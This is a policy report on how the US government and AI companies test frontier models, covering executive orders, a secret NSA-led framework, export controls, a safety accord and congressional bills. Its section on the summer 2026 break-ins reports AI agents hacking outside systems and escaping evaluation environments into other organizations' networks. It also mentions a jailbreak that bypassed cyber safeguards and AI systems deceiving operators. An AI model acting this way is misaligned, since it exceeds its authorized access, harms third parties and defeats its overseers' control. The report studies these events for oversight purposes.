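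The NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department had the same deadline for tests of nuclear and radiological risks. The department had to finish its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out abilities a developer has tried to suppress.

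Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons were to come later. Agencies first had 210 days to write a plan, which had to include ways to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. A foreign government that learned of a secret American project to see whether AI could design a pathogen might reasonably suspect that the United States was developing biological weapons.

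Under this arrangement, other agencies had to send their results to NIST's institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute passed the government's findings and recommended fixes to the developer. Testing remained voluntary for companies.

The memorandum no longer stands. Trump left it in place when he revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and it survived for another 16 months. Then, on June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Three days earlier he had signed Executive Order 14409. Together the two documents cover much less of the testing than NSM-25 did:

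| Task | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | NIST's institute | No single agency |
| Unclassified tests before release | NIST's institute | No agency named |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA, in coordination with NIST's institute | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department | No agency named |
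| Chemical and biological tests | NIST's institute for unclassified tests; several agencies to plan classified ones | No agency named |
| Who receives the results | NIST's institute, the White House and the developer | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Agencies can continue work that the new documents don't mention. The Center still has its agreements with developers, and the Energy Department still has its laboratories. But no presidential document now directs the Energy Department to test commercial models for nuclear risks. NSPM-11 doesn't mention NIST and isn't addressed to the Commerce Secretary.

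NSPM-11 gives the NSA more testing work. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security uses. The White House would review the methods, and agencies would publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for joint red-team exercises with willing companies.

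### Claude Mythos and the 90-day draft

The Trump administration showed little interest in new testing rules before 2026. It changed course largely because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. An attacker with a similar model could exploit those flaws before defenders repaired them. Anthropic held back a general release and gave a preview to about 150 organizations involved in cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

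The White House began meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies about the problem in the spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described an early idea for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy. The Center signed three new agreements with developers in May. But spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed that month over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

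A draft order in May would have asked developers for 90 days of early access. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The June version asks for up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

The difference matters because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to cybersecurity firms on October 1. A 30-day window would open on September 1, when the model might be nearly finished. A 90-day window would open on July 3, so the developer would have to hand over an earlier version or delay the release. The shorter window leaves less time for slow tests, but it is probably enough for a first look. NSM-25 had also given the Energy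 Department 30 days for its initial nuclear evaluations.

### What section 3 of the order does

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* reproduces in full, covers frontier models. It made three officials responsible for creating a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days, by August 1: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through CISA's director.

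The benchmark has to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" and help set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark covers only cyber skills, it would not identify a model that was poor at hacking but could greatly help someone make a pathogen.

The section mentions NIST only once, where it requires the three lead officials to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, while they design the benchmark and framework. Neither the Secretary nor NIST's director is among the people whom the NSA's director must consult before making a designation. NIST can therefore advise on how to build the test but has no say in the result. It had far more responsibility under NSM-25.

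The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

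The order's 30-day period ends on the day the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as ending at public release. The partner release could come weeks before the public launch. The order sets only a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still comply with its text.

Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models, so the NSA can't use the order to block a release. It doesn't restrict agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 explicitly preserves.

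The NSA can assess a developer's model even if the developer declines to give access. Christopher Koopman, who leads the Abundance Institute, warned when the order came out, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is slightly misleading on this point. It describes a benchmark against which "industry may assess their models", but the order has the NSA's director make the determination and lets officials decide when to share assessments.

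Suppose the secret benchmark has 40 tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 20. A model whose true success rate is 45 percent would still reach 20 by luck in nearly a third of test runs. If the benchmark were public, the developer could repeat the test and dispute the result. Under the order, it might learn that the model is covered without seeing the tasks or the score. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the criteria won't go through the public comment process that usually accompanies federal standards. Critics also object that one agency both sets and applies the threshold.

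The label need not hurt a company, because the ability to find software flaws that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to defenders. Section 2 of the order tells CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where the government and companies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

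### The framework that the White House has not published

The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google among the participants.

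Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Models under review would stay in high-security storage, few employees would have access, and detailed logs would record who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems the testers find.

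The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Most leading Chinese models are open, and a policy adviser told Axios that the framework was never meant for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But the exclusion also covers American open models, which is harder to justify. Testing before release is most valuable for open models because nobody can recall their weights once they have been downloaded.

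The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Keeping the test questions secret has an obvious security purpose, but it is much harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how long a review takes or how a company requests one.

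The secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and it appears to have remained so through early December.

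The number of reviews conducted under the framework is also unclear. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and described many conversations with developers. He named no participating company and didn't say whether any had provided an unreleased system, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

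The NSA also uses these models. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was trying out versions of Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience probably makes the NSA a better tester, but the agency also has an interest in the result, since the hacking skill that makes a model dangerous to release also makes it useful for spying. A foreign developer would have a further reason not to take part, since Ropes & Gray warned that submitting models to an American intelligence agency could raise security concerns in the developer's home country.

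### Whether a company can really say no

A developer that ignores the framework breaks no formal rule. Lawfare found it unclear what legal authority would let the president require companies to submit their models for vetting, although existing law allows voluntary tests. People who think the framework is binding in practice point to the government's other powers.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now under export controls. The restrictions applied to anyone outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly check the citizenship of millions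 of users.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak that could bypass Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the episode as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

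The restrictions also disrupted work within the government, including at the NSA, which was using Mythos 5, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 organizations use the model again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. Around the same time, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9, after working closely with the government.

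After these events, a sensible company could see early access as insurance, even without an explicit threat. A developer that gives the government a month with its model might learn about an alarming jailbreak while it can still fix the problem quietly, rather than from a Commerce Department letter after launch, when customers already depend on the product. A person familiar with the framework discussions told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

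Government contracts add to the pressure. NSPM-11 directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law permits and with temporary exceptions. Those policies include making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". The memorandum doesn't say that refusing a pre-release review would count as a violation, but a company with large defense contracts might agree to a review to avoid the risk. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

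Still, none of this proves that the framework is compulsory. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers since 2024, so the June controls were not punishment for refusing. There is no public case of a developer suffering for declining a review under the framework. The controls also rested on export law, which a company can challenge in ways that it can't challenge an informal request. Ropes & Gray seems about right in predicting that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become an expected standard of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

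The government may be putting more pressure on developers than the public can see. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, through what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". It says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but it doesn't name them or say what legal powers officials used. If the article is right, officials are doing in private much of what section 3(c) says the order does not authorize. Outsiders have little way to check, because a developer that accepted such a decision without suing would leave no court record.

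### The reported request on cryptography research

In December 2026, another dispute raised the same question. Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely slow to solve. RSA, one of the most common systems, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. A much faster way to solve these problems could expose bank transfers and private messages, including old ones that someone has recorded.

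The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei gave a similar account three days later but attributed the request to the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

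OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had independently found weaknesses in some current encryption. In the statement, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and they did not announce a pause.

On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The disagreement may be partly about wording, since an agency could ask for tighter control of one line of research and still sincerely say that it isn't slowing AI. But the original reports relied on unnamed sources, so exactly what the NSA asked for remains uncertain.

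If the request was roughly as reported, it went well beyond Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the order covers access to models before developers release them to partners, but it gives the NSA no role in deciding what research companies may do with models they do not release. The agency would have been relying on persuasion, perhaps helped by the companies' knowledge of what Commerce had done in June.

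The episode is weaker evidence that such requests are binding. There is no public sign that the two companies treated this one as an order. They also had good reasons of their own to be careful, since any company would want to avoid being the source of a leak that exposed the world's bank transfers. They could have reached much the same decision as the intelligence agency without being forced.

The RSA case is better evidence for classification itself. A public report on how close each model had come to breaking RSA would have told other governments which methods were working and whose computers to target. But the public needed some of that information, because banks and software makers can't replace encryption they don't know is vulnerable. The NSA issued a public warning and specific guidance for companies that week, sooner than the developers had expected. Secret testing helps defenders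 only if someone tells them the results in time, and the order leaves that decision largely to the officials who run the tests.

### What defense authorization acts require of the Pentagon

Executive Order 14409 deals with commercial models before release. Different rules apply when the Pentagon uses AI for its own work, because the OMB rules for civilian agencies don't cover national security systems. Many of the lasting requirements come from Congress's annual defense authorization acts.

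Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Defense Secretary until June 1, 2026 to set up a team from across the department to assess and oversee AI models. The team has until June 1, 2027 to produce a common framework for assessing the models that the department uses. Section 1513 deals with security against theft and tampering for AI systems that the Pentagon buys.

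Section 1533 should make it harder for each military service to devise its own tests and claim that the results are comparable. It would cover a logistics model that the Army wants to buy. But it doesn't require a commercial developer to submit a model that the Pentagon isn't using, such as a chatbot sold only to the public, no matter how good that model is at hacking.

NSPM-11 added a presidential requirement that officials issue a policy by early September 2026 on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, including what they must report. The policy should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as far as appropriate. A later president could withdraw NSPM-11, but not section 1533.

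The next authorization act, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still an unnumbered House bill when it was printed on December 8, 2026. The text appears to be a compromise, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies one. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) had compared the separate House and Senate versions in July.

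In the bill's title on research and testing, only section 234 has "artificial intelligence" in its heading. It would create a pilot program for tools that automatically monitor the security of data in AI systems. Such tools might show that a model can reach files it shouldn't, but they would not measure whether it could help someone attack a power grid. Sections 217 and 218 cover military testing more generally, including a repository, regional test hubs and an alternative testing route for some purchases. These sections would take effect only if both chambers passed the bill and it became law.

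## The view that companies should test their own models

NIST's Center and the NSA can test an unreleased model only if its developer hands it over. Many people in the industry and senior officials in the Trump administration would leave the testing to the developer too. They want the government to give advice and act against people who misuse AI, but not to decide which tests a company runs or make it wait for the results. President Trump made this argument briefly on September 29, 2026, after six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House. He said that frontier models are complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

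### The reasons for leaving tests to developers

A developer has the training data, the earlier versions of the model, and the engineers who know how to get the best results from it. An outsider who has the model for a few weeks may miss abilities that those engineers would find. The Center ran into this problem with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores fell when testers left out a prompt its developer had supplied.

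Supporters also argue that rules go out of date faster than anyone can rewrite them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that advances in the technology had made the principles in a House task force's December 2024 AI report obsolete. A law that named particular tests might become outdated just as quickly.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, relies mainly on an argument about competition. It credits American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, describes some earlier federal policies as barriers to innovation, and makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It makes no claim about who is best placed to test a model. Its argument is that federal requirements slow American companies down, and how much that matters depends on how much work the requirements involve. The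 Commerce Department estimated that Biden's reporting rule would have taken each company about 333 hours a year. A compulsory test before every release could take far more time, so the argument is stronger against mandatory testing, which no president had imposed, than against the reporting requirement Trump had just revoked.

Officials and companies developed the argument over the next year and a half. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. In March, OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government and warned that burdensome state laws would help China. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this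 early stage". Vance was still arguing for cooperation rather than regulation on the day of the 2026 pledge (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The Center estimated that two leading Chinese models of 2026 were about six and eight months behind American ones. If every American release waited a month for testing, that lead would shrink by a month. It would shrink further with each new model only if testing also delayed work on the next one, and developers can usually keep training while testers examine a finished model. Losing one month of a six-month lead would matter, but an open-ended approval process would reduce the lead much more.

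### What companies promised in 2023 and how well they kept it

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including a promise to test the safety and security of their systems before public release. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) treats the testing promise as a forerunner of Trump's voluntary framework.

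The testing was to include red-teaming by the companies' own staff and by outsiders. The text listed biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, bias, and models' use of tools and ability to copy themselves. Companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

The text set no minimum number of tests, no passing score and no qualifications for the outside red team, and the White House gave nobody the job of checking compliance. The promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of the time. The companies meant their promises to last until regulations on much the same subjects came into force, so on those terms the promises still applied in late 2026.

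In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

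The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could confirm. A company that scored zero for protecting its model weights may have had excellent security and kept quiet about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. But a company that promised to publish safety evaluations and stayed silent broke that promise. An average of 53 percent is poor for a system that relied almost entirely on public attention to keep companies honest.

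Loose wording also made it hard to tell when a company had broken a commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. TechCrunch, a technology news site, questioned the delay, and Google replied that the March release was experimental. The 2023 text did not specify when a report was due or whether an experimental release counted.

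### The break-ins of summer 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, OpenAI later described how autonomous agents had coordinated during the incident, and reports of further hacks by agents followed within days.

Other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these disclosures to the hacking language in the pledge the companies signed in September. That month, Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and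 the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

Several of these incidents happened while companies were testing their models. A developer might give a model hacking tools and tell it to break into a practice network. If nobody notices that the network is connected to the internet, the model may continue its task on a stranger's computer. A law requiring testing before release would not have prevented this kind of accident, and badly contained tests could make it more common. An outside inspection of the test environment might have caught the open connection.

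The evidence about OpenAI's management is more damaging to the case for self-testing. On the day of the White House meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Duball, company emails showed executives pressing for faster model testing, which went ahead without suitable security checks. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff understood the risk before anyone outside the company, as supporters of self-testing would expect, but could not get the people in charge of the schedule to slow down.

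The companies reply that they are correcting themselves. Much of the public record comes from their own disclosures, which no federal testing rule required. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

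Companies also have money at stake. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that a company can't excuse a hack by saying its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. These legal risks give companies good reason to test carefully, but companies had much the same reason in the spring and the break-ins still happened. The break-ins also prompted members of Congress to write bills.

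Even the companies' leaders did not claim that self-testing is a permanent answer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the September pledge "a start", and Amodei said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The text fills a single page. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

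1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
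4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Five of the six companies had also made the 2023 promises; xAI had not. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Testing promised | Internal and external red-teaming before release | Monitoring during training and use, with an outside audit of the controls |
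| Start date | Immediately | None in the text; first deadlines set in December |
| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on significant new models | A committee of the company's board |
| Who checks for the government | Nobody | Nobody named in the text |

Unlike the 2023 testing promise, the Accord covers the training period, which matters because a model can cause harm before its release. But under the 2023 promises, anyone could notice if a company published no report on a major new model. Under the Accord, an auditor could find serious faults and the board could read about them, but the public might learn nothing.

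The companies agreed to deadlines for these steps at a White House meeting in early December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

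There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31, fully keep its promise and receive no audit report for a year. The auditor may also arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. After that, its work will depend on the company's own written policy. The auditor can check that staff made as many attempts to get a model to escape its test environment as the policy requires, but it may have to conclude that the controls are working as intended even if the policy requires five attempts instead of 500.

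Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but Congress requires a separate board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, and public companies must follow common accounting rules. AI auditing has no federal equivalent of the board or the rules.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) still considered the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improve. Some of the companies' promises repeated earlier ones or covered things they were already doing.

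The deadlines are too recent for anyone to have assessed whether the companies met them, and no outside review of the Accord appears to have been published. It should be easy to check whether each company names an auditor by the end of December, which will provide the first evidence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he gave it the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead while protecting "the interests" of Americans, but did not mention the Accord.

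Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group began work in mid-October, starting a 120-day period that ends in February 2027, and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

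In early November, ABC News published a report that the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the Accord. The December meeting was a partial answer, because the Force negotiated the deadlines there and the White House published them. The Force can presumably ask in January whether each company has hired its auditor. But it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it can't demand the auditor's report or punish a company that ignores the question. Its members have other powers through their own agencies, though.

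### What stands behind a broken promise

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and it matters to their choices. For years the agency has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

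The FTC has also acted on claims about AI testing. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when independent testing found it was 53 percent accurate on general writing. Workado agreed to an order that requires reliable evidence for such claims.

The FTC would have a strong case if one of the Accord's signers announced in January that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, when the auditor had only signed a contract. The statement would be false, and business customers might well rely on it. If the company missed the December 31 deadline and admitted it, the case would be much harder, because the agency would have to show that the original promise misled customers about something that affected their decisions. A company that only promised to "aim to" hold a board meeting would be harder still to pursue.

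The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order against the conduct and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

The administration's attitude to this power has changed. In its July 2025 Action Plan, it told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation. After the September 2026 meeting, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse, but not the FTC. Even so, the FTC issued subpoenas to AI companies in 2026.

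The FTC can subpoena internal test records, which the Super Intelligence Force has no legal right to see. The agency could compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with the warnings the company's staff reportedly sent. It could also argue that letting agents loose on other people's computers was unfair, a claim that doesn't depend on any promise but does require proof of substantial harm to consumers. Deception cases, however, give companies a reason to be vague, because the FTC can check published test results and firm deadlines but has almost nothing to check in a promise to take safety seriously.

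## The view that Congress should make testing a legal duty

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that lies about its safety tests, but it can't order the company to run any. NIST, the NSA and the Super Intelligence Force can't either. Congress could give one of them that power but had not done so by December 2026, although members of both parties had written bills on the subject.

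Supporters of a law are mainly concerned about developers that refuse to cooperate. Meta had no agreement with the Center in May 2026, and a new company with a powerful model could refuse every request for access. A statute would bind both. It would also outlast the president who signed it, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in June 2026 that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

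Congress also controls the Center's funding. It gave the Center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One of the July 2026 bills covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, so the Center, the government's main testing unit, had less than a tenth of the cost of one such model.

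Companies also have something to gain from a law that covers the power to stop a release. Officials can already restrict models without a law written for the purpose, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed. A statute could set out what an official must prove, how long an order lasts and where the company can appeal. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that without a statute, governments and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced systems.

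### The main proposals compared

The oldest of the current bills is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a much longer draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, on June 4, 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced its central part as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act*. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles in October.

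| | Risk Evaluation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a covered model | Developers of the most capable models | Frontier developers |
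| Who runs or checks tests | Energy Department | Developer tests, licensed auditor checks | Developer tests, outside auditor checks; the biggest also need a licensed verifier | No tests; Homeland Security checks that shutdowns happen | Still in dispute | Government and outside groups test, auditors check |
| NIST's task | None | Documentation templates, testbeds and benchmarks; the Center licenses auditors | None | None | None reported | Write the standards |
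| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | None reported | Undecided |
| Power to block a release | Only if the developer doesn't take part | None in the sponsors' summary | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Shutdown orders after an incident | Yes, with a court challenge | Not specified |
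| State law | No override | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides laws on certain catastrophic-risk duties, with no end date | No general override | Overrides state AI laws | Not specified |
| Status | In Senate committee | Discussion draft | In House committees | Introduced July 23, 2026 | No text as of mid-September | No bill text |

Only the Risk Evaluation Act clearly has the government test every frontier model itself. Obernolte and Trahan's proposals leave testing to developers but require outsiders to check it.

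### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in a 2023 framework, which never became law. Their more modest 2025 bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program and requires developers to take part.

Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the department asked, the company would have to hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Red teams about as skilled as sophisticated attackers would then try to get around the model's safeguards, in classified tests where necessary. The department would send the company a formal report on the risks it found.

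The company could then release the model, however bad the report was. The bill sets no passing score and bars deployment only by a developer that refuses to take part or withholds material. It also sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't explicitly make a developer wait for the results. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market, which is a stricter requirement than the text contains.

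The sponsors mostly wanted evidence for a later law. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. It would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

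The department would have to measure some things that no current test can. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes attempts by a system to deceive its operators, which a red team can look for. But it also includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which depends on what thousands of employers do after a system is released.

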